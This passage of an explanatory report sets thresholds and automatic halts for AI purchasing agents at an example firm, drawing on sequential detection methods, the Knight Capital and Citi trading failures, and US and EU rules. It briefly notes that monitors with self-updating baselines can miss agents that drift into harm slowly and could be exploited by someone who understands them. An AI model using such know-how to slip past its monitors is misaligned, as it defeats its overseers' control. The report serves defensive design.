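Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, it increases slowly as false halts become rarer. For bad orders, making false halts ten times rarer adds only 1.8 hours, or six more bad orders. Putting F = 8,760 / γ and D = ln γ / I into the cost formula gives the cheapest setting:

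F = r × L / (I × C)

Suppose the bad-order rate doubles four times a year, each false halt costs £2,000, and the fault costs £167 an hour. The cheapest setting allows about one false halt every four years and costs £5,900 a year in total. Allowing one false halt a year would raise the total to £6,700, and allowing 24 would raise it to £51,000. The price fault costs £2,080 an hour, so under the same assumptions its cheapest setting is more sensitive and allows about 2.6 false halts a year.

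A CUSUM designed for one size of fault can miss smaller ones. If the bad-order rate rose to 0.5%, the average hourly score would still be negative, so the total would keep falling back to zero. Calder could run four CUSUMs at once, each tuned to a different size of fault. If each had a limit of ln(4 × 8,760), the combined false-halt rate would still be at most about one a year, and detecting a doubled rate would take about an hour longer.

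Changing the threshold doesn't help if Calder is counting the wrong thing. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a monitor can have almost no power to detect a change if its chosen measure doesn't match that change. For example, a count of bad orders would miss a rise in the cost of each one.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

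Suppose Calder releases a new version of its agents and uses an ordinary significance test to check whether their average price differs from £50. At the 5% level, a single test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If Calder repeats the test every day on all the orders so far, and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19% after ten tests and 37% after a hundred. If Calder kept testing indefinitely, a false alarm would eventually be certain, because each test is another chance for random variation in prices to trigger one.

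The same thing happens with Calder's £51 breaker. If it checked the average once a day, it would cause a false halt about once in 13 years. Checking after every order raises this to about once a year. Frequent checking is still worthwhile because it detects faults sooner, but the threshold has to allow for it.

*Anytime-valid* tests limit the chance of a false alarm however often somebody checks the results. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Calder starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies it after each order by a factor that averages no more than one if the claim is true. The amount it holds at any time is called an *e-value*. Calder can check this amount after every order and raise an alarm if it reaches £20. If the claim is true, the bets are not favourable, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

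For prices, Calder could multiply its £1 by 1 + 0.0016 × (price − £50) after each order. A £90 order would turn £1 into £1.064, and a £10 order would turn it into 93.6p. If the expected price of each order is £50 given everything that came before, the factor averages exactly one, so the guarantee holds even if the price distribution has fat tails or the orders are not independent. If prices rise by 5%, the money grows exponentially on average.

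The same bet is less useful for monitoring that never ends. If Calder bets £1 on a doubled bad-order rate and nothing goes wrong for 30 days, its stake shrinks to almost nothing. If a fault then begins, Calder needs about 24 days just to win back the £1. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo avoid this problem by starting a new bet at every step. Calder would stake a fresh £1 each hour and halt when all its bets together were worth £8,760. If nothing has changed, the bets are worth on average no more than the £1 an hour staked so far. Reaching £8,760 therefore takes at least 8,760 hours on average, so Calder gets at most about one false halt a year.

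CUSUM is a closely related method that tracks the most successful bet instead of the sum of all the bets. Each score it adds is the logarithm of the factor in a bet on the doubled rate. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when normal conditions vary over time because, with the same limit, it never detects a change later than CUSUM does.

Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that such a breaker also limits false halts over shorter periods. With Calder's limit, the chance of a false halt in the first 30 days is at most 720/8,760, or 8.2%. They also give a stricter version that limits the chance of ever having a false halt, but its detection delay increases with the time the system has run normally. Calder can recover from a false halt, so limiting the yearly rate makes more sense.

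A *confidence sequence* applies the same idea to estimates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every order, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, so the intervals have to be wider. With normally distributed prices and the method in Saha and Ramdas, the interval after 20,000 orders would be about 86p either side of the average, compared with 55p for an ordinary interval. Calder could halt the new version as soon as the whole interval was above the highest average it would accept. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a related method that also works backwards from the latest data and can detect a change when the normal average is unknown.

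These guarantees hold only if the baseline is accurate. If Calder's normal bad-order rate were really 0.45% instead of 0.4%, its hourly bets would be profitable even without a fault, and it would have roughly ten times as many false halts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about a method that monitors an AI system's answers step by step. When the method has to estimate normal behaviour from a sample, its guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability.

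### Using short and long windows together

Many breakers use a moving average because it is easy to explain. With a short window, a breaker reacts quickly to large faults but cannot distinguish small ones from chance variation. This table shows how long three windows would take to detect different overcharges if Calder halted when the average was four standard errors above £50.

| Window | Halts at | 50% overcharge | 5% overcharge | 1% overcharge |
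|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | £55.54 | 13 minutes | Usually missed | Usually missed |
| One day | £51.13 | 65 minutes | 11 hours | Usually missed |
| One week | £50.43 | 2.9 hours | 29 hours | 6 days |

A breaker that uses a moving average allows about the same loss before it halts, whatever the size of the fault, because a larger overcharge loses money faster but trips the breaker sooner. The loss is the gap between the threshold and the baseline, multiplied by the number of orders in the window. For the one-day window, that is £1.13 × 20,000, or about £22,600. The loss is £4,600 for the one-hour window and £60,000 for the one-week window.

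Shin and colleagues note that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance. Calder can run all three windows and halt when any trips. The one-hour window would cause nearly all the false halts, about 4.7 a year if it updates after every order, because a year contains so many separate hours. Raising its threshold to 4.5 standard errors would cut this to about 0.6 a year and delay detection of a 50% overcharge by only two minutes.

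Factories have long combined methods similarly, using a control chart for sudden large changes and a CUSUM for small lasting ones. Xie, Moustakides and Xie instead use a short window of recent data to estimate the size of the change, then use that estimate in a CUSUM, so nobody has to choose the size in advance. The window can be much shorter than the detection delay because the CUSUM accumulates earlier evidence.

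### Setting limits from the loss a firm can bear

Calder could also start with the largest loss it would accept from one fault. Mei (2006) takes this approach in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixing the detection delay and then making false halts as rare as possible.

For the 5% price fault, the CUSUM formula gives these results:

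| Average loss Calder accepts | Detection delay | False halts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 2.4 hours | 176 a year |
| £10,000 | 4.8 hours | 3.5 a year |
| £15,000 | 7.2 hours | One in 14 years |

Reducing the acceptable loss from £10,000 to £5,000 causes about fifty times as many false halts. If Calder can accept neither the larger loss nor the extra halts, moving the threshold will not help. Calder would need to use a more precise measure, such as prices adjusted for the mix of goods, or slow the agents down so that a fault costs less per hour.

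For a moving average, a similar calculation gives a longest window of (B / zσ)² orders, where z is the number of standard errors at which Calder halts, σ is the standard deviation of prices, and B is the most it can afford to lose. With four standard errors, a standard deviation of £40 and a loss of £10,000, that is about 3,900 orders, or 4.7 hours. The smallest overcharge this window reliably detects is £2.56 an order, just above the overcharge from the 5% fault. To detect smaller overcharges, Calder would need a longer window and would have to accept a larger loss.

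These are average losses, and an unlucky run could cost more. If a loss above a certain size would threaten the company's survival, the company also needs a firm cap on exposure, based on its cash reserves rather than on past variation. The credit and capital thresholds that US brokers must enforce are caps of this kind.

A threshold can also be so high that it is never reached. In 2016 the brokerage Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle charges that its limits on erroneous orders were too high to work. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. It allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading, in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Some strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which the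 firm cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. Merrill Lynch neither admitted nor denied the findings.

*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the SEC's order by SEC Actions, describes two of the mistakes. In one, a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco all at once when the customer had asked to spread it over the day, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In the other, an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys used the wrong algorithm, and the price fell by more than 99%. Both orders were far below even a 5-million-share limit. The firm periodically checked that its controls were working as designed, but never checked whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful.

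Those limits applied to single orders, but a breaker on totals can fail in the same way. If Calder set its average-price threshold at £60, it would never halt falsely, but overcharges of up to 20% could continue indefinitely. A useful review would work out the smallest fault each threshold can detect and how much money would be lost before the breaker acts. It would also look for temporary changes that were never reversed, such as the limit Citi loosened.

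### Fixed and self-updating baselines

A fixed baseline becomes outdated. With 2% inflation, Calder's average price would rise from £50 to £51 in about a year, and its breaker would halt normal buying. A self-updating baseline, such as the average price over the previous 30 days, avoids this problem, but prices distorted by a fault can also become part of the baseline.

Suppose a fault raises the agents' average price by 5p a day. The 30-day average never lags by more than about 78p, so a breaker that halts at £1 above that average doesn't trip. After 100 days, Calder is overpaying by £5 an order, or £100,000 a day, and has lost about £5 million in total. With a fixed baseline of £50, the breaker would trip after about 20 days, with a loss of about £210,000.

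Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same trade-off in simulated groups of AI agents. Fixed baselines raised alarms when agents were legitimately learning, while self-updating baselines missed agents that became harmful slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off, and someone who understands the baseline could exploit it.

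Calder can reduce the risk by using both kinds of baseline. One breaker would use a self-updating baseline to detect sudden changes, while a second would compare prices with a fixed reference and allow a wider margin, such as 4%. A manager could update the reference every six months after comparing it with suppliers' published prices. If prices rose by 5p a day, the second breaker would trip after about 40 days, by which time Calder would have lost about £820,000. An outside price index would allow a narrower margin, because Calder could adjust the reference for inflation without relying on the prices its own agents paid.

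The method in Saha and Ramdas tests whether any single unchanging distribution could explain all the data so far and raises an alarm when none fits, so it needs no baseline set in advance. It still requires a period of normal data before the fault. If the agents overpaid from their first day, their prices would look stable, so Calder has to check its starting prices against an outside source.

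## Connecting the measurement to an automatic stop

A threshold limits losses only if crossing it blocks the next order. At Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citi in 2022, the firms' own systems calculated the totals, which were far too high, but nothing linked them to a stop. Knight lost more than $460 million and Citi lost $48 million.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), when the router received 212 small orders from retail customers on the morning of 1 August 2012, it sent out millions of child orders over 45 minutes, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

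Knight's router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but the router never received that information.

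Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The unwanted trades collected in Knight's 33 Account, an internal account for trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had given this account a gross position limit of $2 million but had not connected the limit to any automatic control, so it could not block orders. By the end, the firm held $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold short $3.15 billion in 74 others. This gross position of $6.65 billion had built up over 2,700 seconds, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a limit that could block orders would have tripped in about a second.

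A limit of $2 million might have been too tight for the account's normal business, but Knight had no reason to find out because the limit never blocked anything. A much looser limit would still have limited the loss. At the average rate, the position would have passed $100 million after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

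When the trading stopped, the net position was only $350 million, about 5% of the gross figure. A check at that point against a $500 million net limit would have shown no breach.

When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on PMON, a monitor that displayed trades after they had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts and could not stop orders. It also didn't show the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. It fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. The 33 Account held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

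Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. In one attempted fix, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started on those servers too. If an automatic halt had already stopped the router, this mistake would not have caused any more orders.

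### Citi, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citi's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket (a group of orders sent together) worth $444 billion.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a missing price feed helped to hide the mistake. The trader checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. With no price available, the system used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

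The system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings together without scrolling through the list. Traders were used to this window. After an earlier incident in November 2020, another trader had told Citi that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

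One of the soft blocks had a threshold of $100 million for the total value of the basket. Its warning showed no total because of the missing data. A final confirmation window did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to an algorithm designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. This table, based on the FCA's figures, shows what happened to the basket.

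| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on single orders cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system did not accept | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| No control stopped | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls on individual orders stopped about 94% of the basket's value, but the remainder was still more than 400 times the intended sale. The hard block on value, for example, applied only to single orders above $2 billion. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citi's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. In May 2022 its threshold was $4 billion, and the London basket was 111 times that size.

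The New York limit would have worked because it applied to the whole basket before any of it was sent. Citi's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, so a $4 billion limit on completed sales would not have tripped. At that average rate, sales would have taken about 40 minutes to reach the limit.

Another control suspended an order if the share price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citi had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident, 26 months later. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citi returned the limit to 5% four days after the incident.

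The teams monitoring for such errors did not stop this one. The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share indices fell, the covering team phoned Citi's trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team raised the problem by e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders. The FCA and PRA fined Citi nearly £62 million in total.

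Both firms already had the missing control in another part of the business. Citi had its New York block, and Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. A list of a firm's controls can therefore look complete while some routes to the market have none. A better check is to trace an order along each route and identify which limit on a total would block it.

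### What US and EU rules require

Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, was already in force in the US when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It requires US brokers to enforce aggregate thresholds, one on credit for each customer and one on capital for their own trading. The rule is still in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations.

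The SEC said the check has to come before the order because exposure can build up too quickly. An algorithm might send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If a firm took two minutes to notice a fault, the algorithm could already have sent $720 million of orders. One commenter on the draft rule wanted firms to count only completed trades, and to block and cancel orders once those trades had passed the limit. The SEC rejected this for the same reason.

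Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, and it paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came in, but mostly by listing them and confirming that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

The European regulation on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, sets similar but more detailed requirements. Firms must set market and credit risk limits that reflect their capital and risk tolerance, and must automatically block or cancel orders that could breach their own risk thresholds. They must also be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time. The table compares the two sets of rules.

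| Subject | US: Rule 15c3-5 | EU: RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate limits | Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set threshold | Block or cancel orders that could breach the firm's risk thresholds |
| Orders that count | Orders entered, with a discount for those unlikely to trade | All orders sent count at once towards limits on price, value, volume and messages |
| Alerts | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff; early warnings are optional | Automatic alerts within five seconds of the event |
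| Kill switch | Not among the listed controls | Firms must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Control of the limits | The broker, with few exceptions | The firm; one that gives clients direct access sets the limits on their orders |

The US rule doesn't list a kill switch, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

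The European Commission's RTS 6 also allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

ESMA interprets RTS 6 as requiring hard blocks, and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. Soft blocks should have lower thresholds than hard blocks, so that a warning comes first, and dismissing the warning should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Having to retype the basket's value might have exposed the Citi trader's mistake.

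An FCA review of ten trading firms found that compliance with RTS 6 varied significantly, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

### Reserving money before an order goes out

Calder's agents place orders through a separate payment service. Suppose Calder adds a cap on spending of £100,000 in any hour, which is more than twice the normal £42,000. A fault then puts the agents in a loop, and they place ten extra £50 orders a second, or £500 a second. If the cap counts orders as they go out, it blocks them after about two minutes, when the agents have spent about £58,000 more than usual. If the cap counts only payments that have reached the bank, and these appear 20 minutes late, the agents can spend another £600,000 before the total reaches the limit. In general,

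overspend = rate of spending × delay in the data

Knight made this mistake too. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but the limits ignored outstanding orders.

Counting every order in full can also be too strict. In some trading strategies, firms send many orders and expect only a few to trade, so the SEC lets them discount orders by their likelihood of trading, provided they keep checking their estimates. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 orders of $10,000 each and 5% normally trade. The orders count as $10 million in full, or $500,000 with the discount. But a sudden price move, or a fault that sets the wrong prices, could make all of them trade, and the firm's exposure would be 20 times what it had counted. Calder's suppliers accept nearly every order, so a discount would give Calder little extra room, and counting orders in full is safer.

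Even an up-to-date total can fail if many agents check it at once. Suppose there is £500 left under the cap and 100 agents each want to place a £50 order. If they all check the total before any of them orders, each one finds enough room, and together they spend £5,000. The payment service can prevent this by reserving the money first:

1. An agent asks the service to place an order for £50.
2. The service adds £50 to everything spent or reserved in the past hour. If the result is above £100,000, it refuses the order.
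3. Otherwise, it records the reservation and only then sends the order to the supplier.
4. If the supplier accepts, the service replaces the reservation with the actual price. If the supplier refuses, it releases the money.
5. If the supplier doesn't answer, the reservation stays until the supplier's records show whether the order exists.

The service has to finish step 2 and record the reservation for one request before it starts the next. Only the first ten of the 100 agents then get their orders. Calder places an order about every four seconds on average, so this queue causes no noticeable delay.

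A single queue may be too slow for a firm that sends thousands of orders a second to several exchanges. The SEC describes an alternative in which a broker divides a customer's total limit of $1 million into five fixed limits of $200,000, one for each exchange. The limits can never add up to more than $1 million, so the broker does not have to combine the figures before each order. But a customer who has used up $200,000 on one exchange has to stop there, even if the other four limits are untouched. The broker can't transfer the unused amounts without going back to a shared total.

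Reservations work for spending because Calder knows how much an order will add to the total before sending it. They don't work for the bad-order rate because Calder finds out which orders were bad only after sending them, so the breaker for that rate has to act on later orders. When it trips, it signals the payment service to refuse everything new, and Calder has to deal separately with the orders it has already sent.

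### Using hard and soft blocks together

Calder could make the £100,000 cap a hard block and add a soft block at £80,000, which sends an alert to the manager on duty. The agents should not be able to dismiss the alert, since a fault that makes them all overspend could also make them all dismiss it. If the manager is asleep or busy and does nothing, the agents can place at most another £20,000 of orders in that hour before the hard block stops them.

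Sometimes Calder will have a good reason to exceed the cap. If a client opened a new building and needed £70,000 of goods in an hour, total spending would reach about £112,000. Somebody outside the purchasing team could follow the approach in RTS 6, confirming the client's request and approving an extra £70,000 for that client's orders that afternoon. The cap on everyone else's orders would not change. Raising the whole cap to £200,000 would be quicker, but a loop that started the same afternoon could spend an extra £100,000.

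The software should enforce an end date on any temporary change to a limit. FINRA asks brokers whether they use automatic controls to reverse one-off changes to credit limits. Such a control might have returned Citi's 15% price limit to 5% after a month unless somebody renewed it.

Calder also has to restrict who can change the limits. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citi's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the traders didn't know they needed approval. Calder's payment service could reject any change that did not come from two named people.

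### Stopping when the data are late

If a data feed stalls, a breaker can keep showing normal figures. Suppose Calder calculates its average price from bank records, and the records stop arriving while the average is £50. The average will stay at £50 however much the agents overpay, so Calder also has to track the age of the latest record.

A control *fails closed* if it blocks orders when it can't do its check, and *fails open* if it lets them through. Citi's warning on the basket total failed open. It displayed a message that price data was missing, and the trader could dismiss that message along with all the others. If the system had refused any basket whose value it could not calculate, it would have blocked the order.

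To make its breaker fail closed, Calder could have it send the payment service an "all clear" message every ten seconds, but only while the breaker's data are recent and the average price is below the threshold. If the messages stop, the payment service stops accepting orders, whether the cause is late data, a crashed breaker or a broken connection. A breaker that sends a message only to trigger a halt cannot stop anything after it has crashed.

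If the breaker fails closed, every interruption to the data would cause a false halt. Calder can reduce the number of false halts by allowing a limited amount of buying after the last all clear, and it makes sense to set this allowance in pounds instead of minutes. With an allowance of £40,000, normal buying could continue for nearly an hour, long enough to fix many small outages. A 5% overcharge on that amount would cost about £1,900, slightly less than the £2,000 cost of a false halt. In the loop that spends £500 a second, the same allowance would run out in 80 seconds.

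It would be risky to allow much more on the grounds that a fault is unlikely to start during an outage, because outages and faults can have the same cause, and an outage can lead people to work in unusual ways. At Citi, the tool the trader could have used to build the basket was also unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the order directly into the system where the mistake occurred.

### Keeping the stop outside the system it stops

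Power Peg's counter was part of the router's code, so a change to that code disabled it. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but not enough on the orders leaving it. The SEC suggested comparing the two. Because 212 orders went in and millions came out, this comparison would have revealed the fault almost immediately, whatever its cause.

The PRA describes a similar failure at Citi in May 2021. Citi wanted to turn off some checks in its order router that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the router's control on duplicate orders and its price and volume checks. Months later, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Citi's monitoring staff received no alerts, because the disabled control also generated the alerts. The exchange noticed the problem, and by the time Citi stopped it, the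 router had generated 1,066,493 orders.

The rules on client access follow the same principle. Under Rule 15c3-5, a broker must generally have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks on its customers' orders, so a customer's faulty software can't switch them off. RTS 6 requires firms that offer clients direct market access to keep their own controls separate from the clients' controls.

ESMA recommends writing the thresholds for hard blocks into the trading algorithm where possible, so that no order above them can be entered. This makes the thresholds harder for a trader to change, but it wouldn't help if the algorithm were faulty. A firm can put one limit inside the algorithm to catch errors early and another outside it in case the first fails.

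For Calder, the outside limit belongs in the payment service, and a spending limit written only in the agents' instructions would not be a substitute. Three conditions would make the service difficult to bypass:

- The agents have no card numbers, bank details or supplier accounts of their own, so every order has to go through the service.
- The service runs on separate computers, and a different team maintains it. Calder never updates the service and the agents on the same day.
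- The service calculates the spending total from the orders it sends, without relying on the agents' logs.

Calder also has to decide whether to have one stop or several. If its agents ran on eight servers and each server had its own copy of the stop, one outdated copy could let an eighth of the orders through during a halt. With the 5% price fault, that would cost about £260 an hour while everyone believed buying had stopped. A single payment service avoids this problem, but if it breaks down, all buying stops. Calder could keep a spare service ready, as long as both use the same record of reservations. If the spare started with an empty record, the agents could spend up to the cap again.

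## Deciding what the halt stops and how activity restarts

When Calder's breaker trips, it blocks all new orders. It could take a milder action, such as slowing the agents down, or a harsher one, such as cancelling orders they have already placed. The table lists the options in order of severity.

| Action | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The signal is weak or ambiguous | A real fault continues at lower speed |
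| Require approval | Only a few orders need checking | Full volume would need many reviewers |
| Block new orders | A costly fault is likely and its cause is unknown | Orders already sent still go through |
| Cancel outstanding orders | The orders themselves are unwanted | Good orders may go too |
| Stop everything | Nobody can trust the system, for instance after a theft of passwords | Refunds, cancellations and bill payments stop too |

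If Calder cut its agents to a quarter of their normal speed, the 5% price fault would cost £520 an hour instead of £2,080. The £51 breaker would still trip only after 8,000 overpriced orders and a £20,000 loss, but Calder's staff would have four times as long to find the cause before then.

Having people approve each order doesn't work at full volume. Calder places about 833 orders an hour, so if each review took a minute, it would need 14 reviewers on duty around the clock, and they would probably still miss the price fault.

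Whether to block new orders depends on how much the fault costs. Suppose the £2,000 cost of a false halt comes from stopping for eight hours, or £250 an hour. Blocking saves £2,080 an hour if the price fault is real, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 12%. A doubled rate of bad orders costs only £167 an hour, so even if Calder were certain of that fault, it would lose less by letting the agents run for those eight hours, provided somebody started looking for the cause straight away. A long halt also costs more per hour than a short one, because a building can wait a day for light bulbs more easily than it can wait a week.

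Cancelling makes sense for duplicates, where each cancelled order saves up to £50, but it may not for the price fault. If cancelling an order and placing it again costs £3 in fees and staff time, Calder would do better to keep the goods and claim back the £2.50. Trading firms have a stronger reason to cancel, because outstanding orders can still trade after the firm blocks new ones. At Citi, blocking new baskets would not have stopped the algorithm from selling the rest of the basket it already had.

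Stopping everything can also block messages that people need during a halt. In 2019, US exchanges preparing to test a halt lasting the rest of the day found that one system that distributes market data would have rejected their closing prices because it classed them as trades, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

Each action can also apply to only part of the activity. Blocking one supplier with 5% of Calder's orders might cost £12.50 an hour instead of £250. If nobody knows where the fault is, Calder can block everything, then release each part once it has ruled out a fault there. Stock exchanges have separate rules for pausing one share and for halting the whole market.

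### The US market-wide halt

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady reported on the crash in January 1988. The Brady report concluded that shares, share options and index futures (contracts on the future value of a share index) behaved as one market, although their exchanges had separate rules. It recommended circuit breakers that would work across all three. A pause would give traders time to judge prices and find buyers, and would let lenders and clearing houses check who could still pay. US exchanges adopted their first market-wide halt later that year.

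The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, reports that the halt first triggered in October 1997, when the Dow fell 7.2%, and the consensus afterwards was that it had been unnecessary. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell 9.2% without triggering a halt, and this time the consensus was that a halt would have been better. The exchanges then lowered the first threshold to 7% and switched to the S&P 500, a broader index.

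The current rules measure the fall from the previous day's close. If the S&P 500 had closed at 6,000, they would work like this:

| Level | Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The market closes at 4 p.m., so a halt that began at 3:25 would leave only 20 minutes of trading. Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger only once a day, so if trading resumes with the index down 8%, it continues unless the fall reaches 13%. Level 1 has triggered four times under these rules, all in March 2020.

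During a halt, exchanges accept new orders and cancellations but don't match buyers with sellers. They reopen trading in each share with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. Connault gives the example of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Just before one reopening, some buyers were bidding as much as $205 and some sellers were asking as little as $187. About 25,000 shares on each side could trade at $193. Connault notes that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the purpose of a halt that long is to give people time.

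Markets can also restart in stages. Since October 2020, the main US index futures have resumed trading ten minutes into a Level 1 or 2 halt, so share traders can see five minutes of futures prices before their own market reopens.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

After the flash crash, US exchanges also introduced a rule for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The LULD Plan prevents trades outside a band around a reference price. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, but it changes only when the new average is at least 1% away from the current reference price, and each reference price stays in place for at least 30 seconds. For large companies' shares priced above $3, the band extends 5% either side for most of the day and 10% in the last 25 minutes.

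A share enters a *limit state* when the lowest price sellers are asking falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest price buyers are offering rises to the top. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at that price within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

Here is an invented example for a large company's share that trades once a second.

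| Time | What happens | Reference price | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Trades have averaged $25.00, but bad news now cuts the price to $24.30 | $25.00 | $23.75–$26.25 |
| 11:01:48 | The five-minute average is now 1% lower, so the reference changes | $24.75 | $23.51–$25.99 |
| 11:02:10 | A large seller asks only $23.51, which starts a limit state | $24.75 | $23.51–$25.99 |
| 11:02:25 | Some of those shares are still unsold, so the exchange pauses trading | None | None |
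| 11:07:25 | An auction reopens trading at $23.00 | $23.00 | $21.85–$24.15 |

If the seller had made a mistake, buyers would probably have taken the cheap shares within the 15 seconds. The pause is for cases where they don't, and a notice in the Federal Register (2014) explains that pauses accommodate "more fundamental price moves" rather than errors or momentary shortages of buyers or sellers. In this example, the auction price is below the old band, and the new band forms around the auction price.

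A slow fall would not trigger a pause. If the share lost 10 cents a minute, the reference price would follow it down and stay within about 2.5% of it. The price could go from $25 to $20 in 50 minutes without a limit state. The market-wide halt uses a fixed reference, so it would catch a slow fall that affected the whole market. Calder's pair of breakers works similarly, with a self-updating baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed reference to catch slow ones.

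### How the EU regulates halts

EU rules let each trading venue set its own percentages but regulate how it chooses them. Under draft technical standards on halts that ESMA published in April 2025, a venue that runs an order book or regular auctions could use trading halts or price collars, which reject trades outside a set range but let others continue. The venue would normally need both a static reference price that it updates at planned times and a dynamic one that follows recent trades. To use only one, the venue would have to show its national regulator that one was enough.

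Suppose a share opens at €50, and the venue sets a static limit of 10% from that opening price and a dynamic limit of 3% from the last trade. A drop from €52 to €50.40 in a single trade would breach the dynamic limit, although the price would still be above where it opened. A series of small falls to below €45 would breach the static limit.

Under the draft, each venue would have to write down its method for setting these limits and review it at least once a year. In setting them, the venue would have to consider how easily the instrument trades, how volatile it is, relevant prices in other markets, and how often the halts triggered in previous years. Calder could also check how often each breaker tripped in its own yearly review, since one that tripped 20 times or not at all would need a closer look.

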